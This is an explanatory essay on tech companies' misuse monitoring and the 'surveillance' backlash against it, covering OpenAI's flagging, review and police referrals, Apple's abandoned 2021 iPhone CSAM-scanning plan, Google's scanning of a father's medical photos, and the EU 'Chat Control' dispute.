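# When safety monitoring is called surveillance: public backlash and the pressure on technology and AI companies to drop oversight

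## What is safety monitoring, and why do people call it surveillance?

Safety monitoring, or misuse monitoring, is when a company looks for harmful or forbidden use of its own service and acts on what it finds. Email providers, photo storage services and social networks have done it for years, mostly to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AI chatbot companies look for a wider range of conduct, including threats, weapons development and plans for violence. A company has to check everyone's use of a service to find the few people who misuse it, and many of the others call this surveillance when they learn of it. Sometimes their objections grow into a backlash, meaning they are organised or widespread enough to harm the company or government behind the monitoring. Some companies have responded to a backlash by withdrawing or redesigning what they had built.

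### The process step by step

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a convenient example because its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) covers the whole process from an automated flag to a call to the police. The document was written with violent users in mind. Because it is the company's own account, it shows what staff are supposed to do, not how reliably they do it.

Monitoring starts with automated systems that check what users type and upload, and how they behave, for signs of rule-breaking. Users and outsiders also report possible violations, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

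Almost every dispute about monitoring involves two tools, hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends perceptual hashing, which still works after someone resizes or compresses an image. Hash matching can only find files that are already catalogued, so to detect new material a company needs a classifier, a program that estimates how likely content is to belong to a forbidden category. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using both tools on uploads, with a classifier from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn to catch uncatalogued images.

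Classifiers produce false positives, meaning they wrongly flag innocent content or people. The number depends on the tool and on the score at which the company decides to act. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports figures for an image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026. Reviewers at fal, an early tester, checked the classifier's highest-confidence flags and confirmed 72% of them as previously unknown CSAM. At another tester, invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. With figures like these, a company should not close an account or call the police because of a flag alone.

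The next stage is human review, in which company staff or contractors read flagged content. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer review. The company limits their access and requires them to keep what they read confidential, but at this stage a stranger still reads what a user wrote.

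If the reviewers find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. For lesser breaches, it can warn the user or restrict their access. Users can appeal, and the company reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. Most cases go no further than the company and the user.

A small share goes on to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is called a referral, meaning that the company chooses to report a user rather than responding to a legal demand. OpenAI revised its referral threshold, the degree of danger required for a referral, after a mass shooting by someone it had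 earlier banned. Under the April 2026 version, a case can meet the threshold even if the user never stated a target, a means and a time.

### Where the checking happens

How much a company can see depends on where it runs its checks. Chatbot companies mostly run them on their own servers. A user's words have to reach those servers for the model to answer, so the company can ordinarily read them and later review whatever it has kept. OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days for its API, the interface through which other businesses build on its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' output. Some customers get approval for zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs after answering. Even then, OpenAI scans incoming images for CSAM and keeps any suspected ones for staff to review. It has also begun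 to offer designs in which software checks the traffic and staff do not normally read it.

A company cannot check end-to-end encrypted content on its servers, because only the people communicating can decrypt it. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking content on the user's own device before it is uploaded or encrypted. The company then learns only what the software on the device sends back, which may be no more than the fact that a file matched. Although the company sees far less than it would on a server, client-side scanning has provoked some of the strongest objections, because it runs on a device the user owns and checks messages the company previously could not read.

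The AI model can also act as a checkpoint. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, and it can refuse without anyone at the company seeing the conversation. The model used to have only the current conversation as context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a specially trained model. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. If a user talked last week about hurting someone, ChatGPT can then answer an ordinary-looking question from that user more carefully. In the company's own tests, safe responses in cases of possible harm to others improved by 52% across separate conversations.

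A refusal stops one answer but gives the company little information. In a case from OpenAI's report on malicious uses of its models, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". From those, OpenAI's investigators gathered that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without the model and that there had been many earlier ones, which the company would not have learned from refusals alone.

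### Four activities that headlines run together

When people complain that a company "reads your chats", they may mean that it searches for misuse, trains on user data, answers police demands or makes referrals. These practices have different purposes and rules, and people who object to one are often thinking of another.

Training means using people's conversations to improve the model. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and on business customers' conversations only if they opt in. Opting out does not stop misuse monitoring. ChatGPT's temporary chats are not used for training unless the user saves them, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The company allows authorised staff and contractors to look at user content to investigate abuse or a security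 incident, give support, handle legal matters and improve the models, and opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons.

When police demand data, they already have someone in mind, and the company looks up the records. OpenAI requires American authorities to produce at least a subpoena for details such as a name or payment record, and a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats. It makes an exception for emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. It tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids that or the circumstances are exceptional. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account details, 62 of 75 requests for content, and one of ten emergency requests. In a referral, the company contacts the police first, and they may never have heard of the user before.

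Reports of child abuse fall somewhere between a search and a referral, because the company is legally required to make them. American companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit national clearing house that passes them to police forces around the world. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in that year, and five companies accounted for more than three-quarters of those that came from industry. Federal law requires a company to report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking once it becomes aware of it, but does not require the company to search for it. Companies that do search can use NCMEC's list of hashes, as 78 had chosen to do by the end of 2025. NCMEC's analysts examine an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list. A company that stopped searching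 would have much less to report, but would not breach its reporting duty.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives counts for the first half of 2026. The nearest figure for referrals over possible violence is for the following quarter, from *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

| What OpenAI counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |
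| Government requests for account details | January–June 2026 | 620 |
| Government requests for content | January–June 2026 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Referrals over possible violence | July–September 2026 | more than 200 |

Reports to NCMEC outnumbered government requests of all kinds by about 160 to one. The number of reports is not the number of people reported, because OpenAI may file several for the same user or image, and it files supplements in the worst cases. Government requests are few but growing fast, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, counted in the same categories. These figures exclude national security requests, which American law lets companies publish only in broad ranges. At a pace of 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI would be reporting users to the authorities on its own initiative about half as often as governments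 ask it for data. One quarter is weak evidence of a pace, but the number of referrals is clearly not negligible.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies to report separately on government orders, notices from users and moderation they undertake on their own initiative. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* records no orders from member states that year, so any moderation its European users encountered had another origin.

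### When monitoring counts as surveillance

In ordinary use, surveillance is the systematic observation of people to gather information about them, or to influence or manage them. It can be open, like a camera over a shop door, and businesses can do it as well as states. Scholars who study monitoring through data distinguish between watching a particular person for a specific reason and watching a whole population in the hope of finding suspects. Critics nearly always accuse technology companies of the second kind, in which a powerful company with its own purposes watches everyone without suspecting anyone in particular.

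Automated detection clearly fits two parts of the definition of surveillance, because it checks everyone and does so without prior suspicion. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe has given no cause for a check, but the software runs anyway. Human review and referral fit the definition less well. In its child-safety work, OpenAI says that staff review content only after a classifier has flagged it, and that a referral requires evidence that a particular person poses a danger. A critic can reply that a classifier's guess is weak grounds for suspicion, which seems fair given how classifiers perform.

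The purpose of monitoring is harder to settle. A company that looks for a would-be killer is protecting other people, but it is also protecting itself from lawsuits and bad press, and it writes the rules it enforces. Some scholars use the term "surveillance capitalism" for companies' mass collection of personal data to turn it into a commodity. Monitoring for misuse doesn't fit that definition, though training on users' conversations comes closer. People who distrust a company over its handling of data are also unlikely to believe what it says about safety. The news site Futurism collected reactions to OpenAI's police referrals, including one from Michelle Martin, a labour researcher at Harvard Law School. She called the company a "surveillance, theft and death machine", combining a complaint about monitoring with two others.

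Hardly anyone calls spam filters surveillance, although they check every message without prior suspicion and benefit the email company as well as the user. The worst they can do is lose a message. People seem to use the word "surveillance" when the checking can lead to a human reader, a closed account or a police visit, and when they fear where it may lead. One fear is function creep, the extension of a monitoring system to purposes it was not introduced for. Another is the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or searches because they think someone is watching. A company cannot answer either fear just by accurately describing what its system does today.

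Calling a measure "surveillance" partly describes it and partly judges it. Framing is the choice of words and comparisons that presents a measure in a particular way, such as child protection or surveillance. Both labels can be accurate for a scan of everyone's photos.

### Weaker monitoring and less visible monitoring

A company that wants to end accusations of surveillance can weaken its monitoring so that it finds or acts on less. It might drop a category of harm from its classifiers, cut the number of reviewers or raise the referral threshold. It can also leave the monitoring as it is but make it less visible to users, for example by moving the explanation to a page few people open or by no longer publishing counts. Weaker monitoring lets more misuse through, which less visible monitoring doesn't necessarily do, but reduced visibility makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the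 company is treating its users fairly.

Monitoring can produce fewer flags without becoming weaker. OpenAI estimated that its November 2026 image classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, Newsroom America reported. If so, each flag would be about twice as likely to be right, and reviewers would look at fewer innocent people's pictures.

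Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has stopped monitoring or only stopped reporting on it, and they can't tell if it publishes nothing. If a company's published referrals fell by half, it might have fewer dangerous users, a higher threshold for referral, or a new way of counting. Rijo complained that OpenAI published its figure of more than 200 referrals without an earlier quarter for comparison or the number of users or conversations behind it. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of accounts it bans.

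## What happened when Apple proposed to scan photos on the iPhone?

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage service. It cancelled the plan sixteen months later without launching the system. Few companies have given up a monitoring system so publicly after people called it surveillance. The case is also odd because the system would have shown Apple far less of its customers' photo libraries than Google's scanning already showed Google.

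### How the matching would have worked

Apple explained the design in two documents that month. *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) is a short technical summary. The longer *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) covers how someone might abuse the system and how Apple meant to prevent it.

The phone would first turn each photo into a fingerprint with NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. The fingerprint would stay the same even if someone cropped the picture slightly or turned it black and white. NeuralHash would be used to find copies of known abuse images, not to judge what a photo showed, so a parent's new picture of a child in the bath would match only by accident.

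Apple would add a hash to the list only if at least two child-safety organisations, working under different governments, had supplied it. NCMEC was to be one of these organisations. Apple would then encrypt the list and include it in the operating system, so that every iPhone carried the same copy.

The comparison used private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding what two lists have in common without revealing anything else on them. The phone would compare the photo's fingerprint with the encrypted list but could not read the result. It would put the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher" and upload the voucher with the photo. Apple's server could remove one of the voucher's two layers of encryption only if the photo matched, and the other only if the account had enough matches.

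For the second layer, Apple used threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into shares and requires a set number of them, the threshold, to rebuild it. In Apple's example, a secret is split into a thousand shares, and any ten can recover it, but nine reveal nothing. Each matching photo would in effect give Apple one more share. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches while they were below the threshold. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021), a post on a cryptography research blog, described this as a new variant of the method that was interesting regardless of one's view of the policy.

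Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matches. Above that, its server could open only the vouchers for the matching photos. Apple would then check the low-resolution copies against a second, separate hash, and if they matched again, an Apple employee would look at them. Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC only if the reviewer confirmed they were CSAM. The user could appeal.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion. It had tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and got three false matches, and on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults and got none. To be safe, it then assumed an error rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any customer had. Apple said the assumed error rate left a margin of two orders of magnitude, though its figures give a factor of about 33.

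The arithmetic works if errors are independent. At one error in a million, a library of a million photos would produce one false match on average, and the chance of reaching 30 would stay below one in a trillion until the library held roughly six million. But photos in one library are not independent, because people take a dozen near-identical shots of the same scene, and if one matched by chance the others might too. The calculation also doesn't account for people who deliberately make innocent pictures match. Apple relied on the second hash and the reviewer to catch these cases, and no one outside the company saw how well they performed.

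### The nudity warning announced on the same day

Apple announced two other features alongside the photo matching. One would make Siri and search offer help to people who asked how to report abuse, and warn those who searched for CSAM. The other was a warning in Messages, Apple's texting app, which much of the coverage confused with the photo matching.

The Messages feature would use a classifier on the phone to detect sexually explicit pictures, but only on children's accounts where a parent had turned it on. A child who received or tried to send such a picture would see a warning and could then choose whether to view or send it. Parents of a child under 13 could also choose to be notified if the child went ahead. Apple would learn nothing, and the feature would not compare pictures with any list or report anyone to the police.

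One feature looked for any nudity on some children's phones and told at most a parent. The other looked for known illegal images in anyone's uploads to iCloud Photos and could lead to a report to NCMEC. People who confused the two believed that Apple would use AI to search everyone's private messages for nudity and call the police. *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage* (Schneier, 2021), a post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, shows how easily this happened, because its headline uses one alarming word, "backdoor," for both features.

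Each feature drew different critics with different objections. *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*, from the American think tank New America, discussed the features separately. It raised the concern that the Messages warnings would affect LGBTQ+ young people more often and might expose them to abusive parents, an objection that doesn't apply to photo matching. Apple caused much of the confusion between the features by launching everything under one name. Craig Federighi, its head of software, admitted to the *Wall Street Journal* a week later that introducing the two features together had been a recipe for confusion.

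### From announcement to cancellation

Objections began within hours. Christopher Parsons, a privacy researcher, wrote in *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material* that Apple would conduct "pervasive surveillance of the devices that it sells". Thousands of people, including many security researchers, signed an open letter asking the company to halt the plan. On 19 August, more than 90 civil-society organisations from around the world sent their own letter.

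Apple's first response made the backlash worse. On 6 August the news site 9to5Mac published an internal memo in which an Apple vice-president told staff that some people misunderstood the features. He passed on a note of thanks from a manager at NCMEC, who dismissed the critics as "the screeching voices of the minority". Apple had circulated the phrase, and critics quoted it as the company's own attitude. A petition shows that objectors are organised, but it is little evidence of whether most iPhone owners agreed with them.

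Some of the critics worked at Apple. Reuters reported on 12 August that employees had posted more than 800 messages about the plan in an internal chat channel. According to MacTrast, an Apple news site, they worried that the technology could be misused to scan for other types of content.

On 13 August, Apple published the threat-model review. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) presented it as an attempt to answer fears of mass surveillance by governments. Apple first disclosed the threshold of 30 that week, in interviews and in the review, having left it out of the technical summary. The Independent reported that Apple said it was still going ahead.

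Within about two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash that was already present but unused in iOS 14, the iPhone software of the time. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made innocent-looking pictures with the same fingerprint as other pictures. Researchers also showed that people could alter images to evade this kind of matching. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that a second, secret hash would catch deliberate false matches.

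The false matches were less dangerous to innocent people than they sounded. To get someone reported, an attacker would have had to put at least 30 falsely matching pictures into the victim's library, get them past a second hash that nobody outside Apple could examine, and then fool a human reviewer. Flooding Apple's reviewers with junk would have been easier. But the episode weakened Apple's claim that people could trust the system because experts had designed it well.

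On 3 September, Apple delayed the launch, citing "feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others". It said it would take some months to collect input and make improvements. In December 2021, it released the Messages warning without the notifications to parents, so the feature reported nothing to anyone outside the phone. The same month, it removed references to the photo matching from its child-safety web page.

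Apple confirmed on 7 December 2022 that it had dropped the plan for good. The same day, it announced that customers could choose end-to-end encryption for nearly everything in iCloud, including photos, which would prevent Apple from looking at them. It told *Wired* that companies could protect children without combing through personal data.

Apple gave fuller reasons for dropping the plan in August 2023, after a new child-protection group, the Heat Initiative, demanded that it revive the scanning. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. He also warned of a "slippery slope of unintended consequences", in which scanning for one type of content would lead to bulk surveillance and demands to search encrypted messages. Two years earlier, Apple had told critics that its design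 ruled out this kind of expansion.

### The function-creep argument

The critics' most complete case was *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), published in October 2021, after the delay. Fourteen computer scientists and security experts wrote it, including several who had helped to invent modern cryptography. Without accusing Apple of bad faith, they wrote that it had used some of the best talent in the field and still had not produced a trustworthy design, and they took this as evidence that nobody could.

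Abelson and colleagues' argument begins with the scanner's location. A server can scan only what people upload to it, while a scanner on the phone runs alongside notes, messages and photos their owner never meant to share. Apple's scanner would have checked only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but that limit was a setting. They argued that a minimal change would make the scanner report any targeted picture on the device, whether or not the owner backed it up. Another software update could extend it from photos to text, voice or video.

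The list of targets is just as easy to change, and harder for outsiders to check. A hash-matching program can match a picture of a protest in the same way as a picture of abuse. Nobody can legally publish the pictures behind a CSAM list, because possessing them is a crime, so users have no direct way to find out which pictures their phones are scanning for.

Governments have the motive and the means to widen the search. The European Union was already discussing scanning for terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. According to Abelson and colleagues, the EU, Britain and Australia all had laws that could compel a company to use existing scanning technology to search for other material. In less democratic countries, the targets would probably include gay people, activists and political rivals. Abelson and colleagues cited the precedent of Green Dam, a program that China required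 on all new PCs from 2009. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities.

The argument is also economic. Searching people has always been expensive, which limits how many a government can search. The average American wiretap in 2020 cost $119,000. Once a scanner is on a billion phones, searching one more person costs almost nothing, and the law is the main protection left.

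Apple had answers to many of these objections. To secretly add a picture to the list, a government would have to get it into the databases of two organisations in different countries. It could not target one person, because every phone had the same list, and users could check that they had the standard version by comparing a code on their phone with one Apple published. Independent auditors could verify that the list contained only hashes that both organisations had supplied. Even if a political picture got through, Apple's reviewers would see that it was not CSAM and report no one. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add anything other than CSAM.

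These safeguards look strong against secret tampering. A spy agency would have to corrupt two organisations, wait for a target to collect 30 of the planted pictures, and then coerce Apple's reviewers. Abelson and colleagues replied that two governments can collude, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. This reply seems weak as long as Apple chooses whose lists it accepts.

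The critics have a stronger case about open pressure from governments. Apple wrote all of its safeguards, including the threshold of 30, and could change them, and a government can pass a law requiring it to. Apple's promise to refuse then depends on its willingness to defy that government or leave the country. Its record is mixed. It moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and in September 2021 it removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. But in 2016 it fought an FBI demand to write software for breaking into an iPhone. In 2025 it stopped offering end-to-end encrypted iCloud storage in Britain after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

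Apple writes the iPhone's software and could add a scanner to it at any time, so a government could demand one whether or not Apple had built one to find CSAM. Cancelling the plan therefore did not remove the danger. But governments more readily demand a tool they know exists. A company that has already built a scanner also cannot tell a judge that building one would be unreasonably difficult, or warn the public that nobody knows whether it would work.

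Apple never launched the system, so the only evidence on whether its use would have expanded comes from elsewhere. Large platforms began using hash matching against CSAM around 2009, and by the end of 2016 several had agreed to share hashes of terrorist propaganda, so the technique did spread to a second kind of content. They did this openly, though, and there is no publicly known case of a government secretly adding political pictures to NCMEC's list. Nine months after Apple's announcement, the European Commission also proposed a law that could require companies to scan encrypted services. This evidence makes some expansion likely, but it gives much less support to the fear of secret searches for dissidents in democracies. Green Dam shows that the fear is reasonable for people living under other governments.

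### What child-protection groups said

NCMEC and Thorn welcomed Apple's plan. They argue that the people in abuse images also have a claim to privacy. These images can circulate for decades, and many survivors describe each new copy as a further violation. A list of known images lets a company find those copies while leaving other people's photos alone. Campaigners add that collectors sometimes abuse children themselves, so a report about an old picture can lead the police to a child in danger now. In their view, the critics were weighing a possible future harm against harm that was already happening.

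The system's likely benefit is harder to judge. It covered only photos in iCloud, so a user could avoid it by turning iCloud Photos off. A person with 20 known CSAM images would have stayed below the threshold. The system could not find new CSAM images, and it did not check video, which according to Abelson and colleagues had made up most CSAM for some years. They concluded that the people it was meant to catch would find ways to avoid it.

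Some offenders would certainly have avoided Apple's scanning. But other companies scan openly too, and they still find enormous numbers of files every year. Many offenders are evidently careless or don't believe that anyone is looking. Apple's plan would probably have caught a good number of them, so cancelling it was a real loss, to be weighed against the risk of function creep.

### Why Google's scanning drew less protest

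By 2021, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had been scanning their servers for CSAM for about a decade. Google's scanning goes further than Apple's proposal. Since 2018 Google has used a classifier to look for new abuse images as well as hashes to find known ones, and it doesn't need 30 matches before it can see an image, as Apple would have. Apple called its design "significantly more privacy-preserving than cloud-based scanning", which was right if privacy means how much the company learns about innocent people's photos. Yet server-side scanning had never caused a comparable outcry.

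A likely reason for the backlash is that the scanning would have happened on the phone itself. Abelson and colleagues argued that scanning on the device erases the boundary between what people share and what they keep private. Someone who uploads a photo to Google hands it to another party, under terms of service that forbid certain content. A phone is more like a drawer at home. Antivirus software also scans a device, but it works for the owner, whereas Apple's scanner would have worked against the owner if it found anything. People may well resent that even if they have nothing to hide.

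Apple's reputation for privacy also contributed to the backlash. In 2019 the company had put up a billboard in Las Vegas promising that "what happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone", and customers who had bought iPhones on that promise felt cheated. But reputation cannot be the whole explanation, because Apple had been scanning iCloud Mail on its servers for known abuse images since 2019 and hardly anyone had objected.

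The two Apple systems also differed in how people learned about them. Apple confirmed the email scanning in reply to a reporter's question. It announced the photo matching with a press release, technical papers and interviews, which gave critics a date to organise around and a design to criticise. Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for publishing so much before launch, but other companies could easily conclude from the backlash that they should publish less. Because the systems differed in both where they scanned and how they were publicised, comparing them can't show which counted for more.

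In August 2022, a year after Apple's announcement, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that server-side scanning had harmed a San Francisco father in the way Apple's critics had warned about. In February 2021 the father, whom Hill called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video consultation, so he took some with his Android phone, which backed them up to Google automatically. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

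Two days after he took the pictures, Google closed Mark's account. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photos and his phone number, which was also with Google. He appealed and explained about the infection, but the company refused to restore the account. Google had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his searches, location history and messages. The investigator decided that no crime had occurred, but Google still would not give the account back. Hill found that almost the same thing had happened to a second father, in Houston.

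Apple's design would not have flagged Mark, because his photos were new and so not on any list, and there were far fewer than 30 of them. Google's classifier is designed to find unknown images, and it flagged one of his. No program can reliably tell an abusive picture of a naked child from a medical one without knowing why someone took it. A human reviewer then checked the photos and upheld the decision. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness. Human review is meant to catch false positives, but this reviewer had the same picture as the software and no more context.

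The story drew a good deal of criticism, but Google carried on scanning. Apple had faced far heavier protest and withdrawn a system that had harmed no one. If people objected to monitoring in proportion to the harm it did, Google would have faced the heavier protest. They seem to have reacted more strongly to a new kind of access, announced in advance by a company they had trusted, than to an old practice with a known victim.

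### What Apple's retreat cost

American companies must report the CSAM they find, so NCMEC's yearly counts give a rough idea of how hard each company searches for it. Apple filed 265 reports in 2020, 160 in 2021, 234 in 2022 and 267 in 2023. That year, Google filed about 1.47 million, and Meta's services, including Facebook and Instagram, filed about 30.6 million.

The gap doesn't show that Apple's customers had thousands of times less to report, or how much abuse Apple missed, partly because the companies run different kinds of services. Meta runs social networks, where a single file can spread to thousands of people and produce a report each time. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the content it reported in two months of 2020. Apple's iCloud is mostly private storage, which would produce fewer reports even with thorough scanning. Google is a fairer comparison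 because it also stores people's photos and files, and it filed more than 5,000 times as many reports as Apple.

Police records give some direct evidence of what Apple was missing. The British children's charity NSPCC asked police forces in England and Wales for their records and found 337 offences involving child abuse images and Apple's services in the year to March 2023, more than Apple reported worldwide in all of 2023. Apple's counts did not fall after the cancellation, because it had never scanned iCloud Photos, but it gave up the increase that scanning would have brought.

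Two survivors of childhood abuse, using the names Amy and Jessica, sued Apple in 2024 for not scanning, saying that images of their abuse had circulated on iCloud for years. They pointed to the abandoned plan as proof that Apple knew about the problem and had a way to tackle it. They wanted to represent about 2,680 victims and sought $32.8 billion, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026). Apple told the court that it had dropped NeuralHash to avoid risking its users' security and privacy.

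Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case in July 2026. She accepted Apple's defence under Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes her view that it was up to lawmakers "to fix this problem", since no existing law requires a company to search for CSAM. She also wrote that the victims "deserve better", according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. The plaintiffs cannot file the same claims again, but their lawyers said they were considering an appeal.

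The ruling leaves an American company with more to lose by proposing to scan than by not scanning. Apple's proposal brought bad publicity and angered its staff within days. The legal claim over its failure to scan took three years to reach a courtroom, and a federal judge has now ruled that Apple is not liable.

West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Apple in February 2026 over product designs that he says let CSAM go undetected. The state describes the suit as the first of its kind by a government body. Apple tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that its compliance with federal reporting rules entitled it to be heard there. A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court in July, according to *Federal judge rules that West Virginia's lawsuit against Apple will remain* (Lawrence, 2026). Apple gave notice that it would appeal, and no judge has yet ruled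 on whether Apple should have been scanning.

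## Why has the European Union fought since 2022 over scanning private messages?

American law doesn't require companies to look for CSAM, but in May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that could have forced them to search private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones. Its official name was the Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, and its opponents called it "Chat Control". By December 2026 the EU still had no permanent law, and most of the argument had moved from compulsory to voluntary scanning. A temporary exception to EU privacy law allows companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily.

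### Facebook's pause of 2020 and 2021

The exception dates from a change in telecoms law that had little to do with child abuse. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications, but it did not cover messaging apps or webmail until 21 December 2020, when a wider definition of "electronic communications service" took effect. The present version of the exception, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), recounts this history. After the 2020 change, companies could no longer rely on general data protection law to justify searching their users' messages.

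Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and several others continued despite the same legal doubt. Over the next 18 weeks, NCMEC received 58% fewer reports concerning the EU. The EU passed the first version of the exception in July 2021, and Facebook later resumed scanning. By the Commission's count, reports concerning the EU reached about 1.5 million in 2022, compared with roughly one million in 2020. Facebook's return cannot explain all of that growth, because the total rose well above its old level.

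The pause was close to a natural experiment, since Facebook stopped scanning because the law changed, not because crime had. It is good evidence that one company's scanning produced more than half of Europe's reports, but it doesn't show whether abuse rose or fell. People who shared CSAM on Facebook could go on sharing it while NCMEC received reports about fewer of them. Many of the missing reports may also have been about copies of the same files. To measure how much the pause harmed children, researchers would need to know how many abusers the police would have caught through the missing reports.

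### How many reports help the police

Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. They confirmed 852 (20%) as CSAM, classed 471 (11%) as false positives, and neither confirmed the rest nor dismissed them as innocent. Opponents and supporters of scanning disagree about this large unresolved group. Opponents can correctly say that four in five referrals were not confirmed as abuse material, and supporters can correctly say that only one in nine was classed as a mistake.

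German figures cover far more reports. Germany's federal police received 205,728 in 2024 and judged that about 48% showed nothing criminal under German law. Many of these may not be software errors, because American companies report what appears to break American law, which differs from German law. That explanation would do little to reassure someone whose lawful private picture ended up with the police. But the remaining reports, more than 100,000, did point to a possible crime.

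The police may not be able to use that many reports. ZAC NRW's *Statement for the public hearing* (2023), written by a cybercrime unit of the Cologne prosecutors, describes an investigation system short of staff and equipment, where analysing digital evidence sometimes takes years. The unit relies heavily on NCMEC's reports and did not know of a less intrusive method that would work as well as scanning unencrypted content on servers. But it found that encryption seriously obstructed child abuse investigations in only a very small number of cases. That finding is strong evidence because the unit would benefit from wider powers. It weakens the case for extending scanning to encrypted messages much more than the case for existing scanning.

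Software is likely to make more errors when it looks for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. It can't identify grooming by matching a hash, so it has to interpret the conversation. The German Society for the Protection of Children (2023) noted that the Commission expected one in ten automatic grooming reports to concern a lawful conversation, and warned that millions of innocent exchanges could soon be reported. Millions seems too high, since it would take tens of millions of grooming reports, many times the number of all reports concerning the EU. More convincingly, the society also criticized the Commission for taking its accuracy figures from the companies that supplied the systems, without independent tests.

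### What the Commission proposed

The 2022 proposal would have created detection orders requiring companies to scan, which the temporary exception only permits them to do. Every messaging or hosting company would first have assessed the risk of abusers using its service and taken steps to reduce it. If a national authority still saw a significant risk, it could have asked a court or an independent administrative body for an order. The order would have named a service, a period and a type of content (known CSAM, new CSAM or grooming). A new EU Centre would have supplied the company with hashes and other indicators to search for, and checked its reports before passing them to the police.

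Each of these orders would have applied to one service for a limited time, and in that sense they were targeted, as supporters said. But the company would have searched the messages of people on that service whom nobody suspected of anything. ZAC NRW pointed out that an authority would not have to show that abusers used the service on any particular scale, and that the draft had no exemption for small companies. It expected that almost any communication service could receive an order.

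The draft largely avoided the term "end-to-end encryption" and did not tell companies how to comply, but it did not exempt encrypted services. ZAC NRW concluded that WhatsApp, Signal and similar services would have to use client-side scanning, the method Apple had put on hold eight months earlier. Apple's critics had feared that governments would take over a company's scanner, but under the EU proposal a public authority could require a company to use one from the start.

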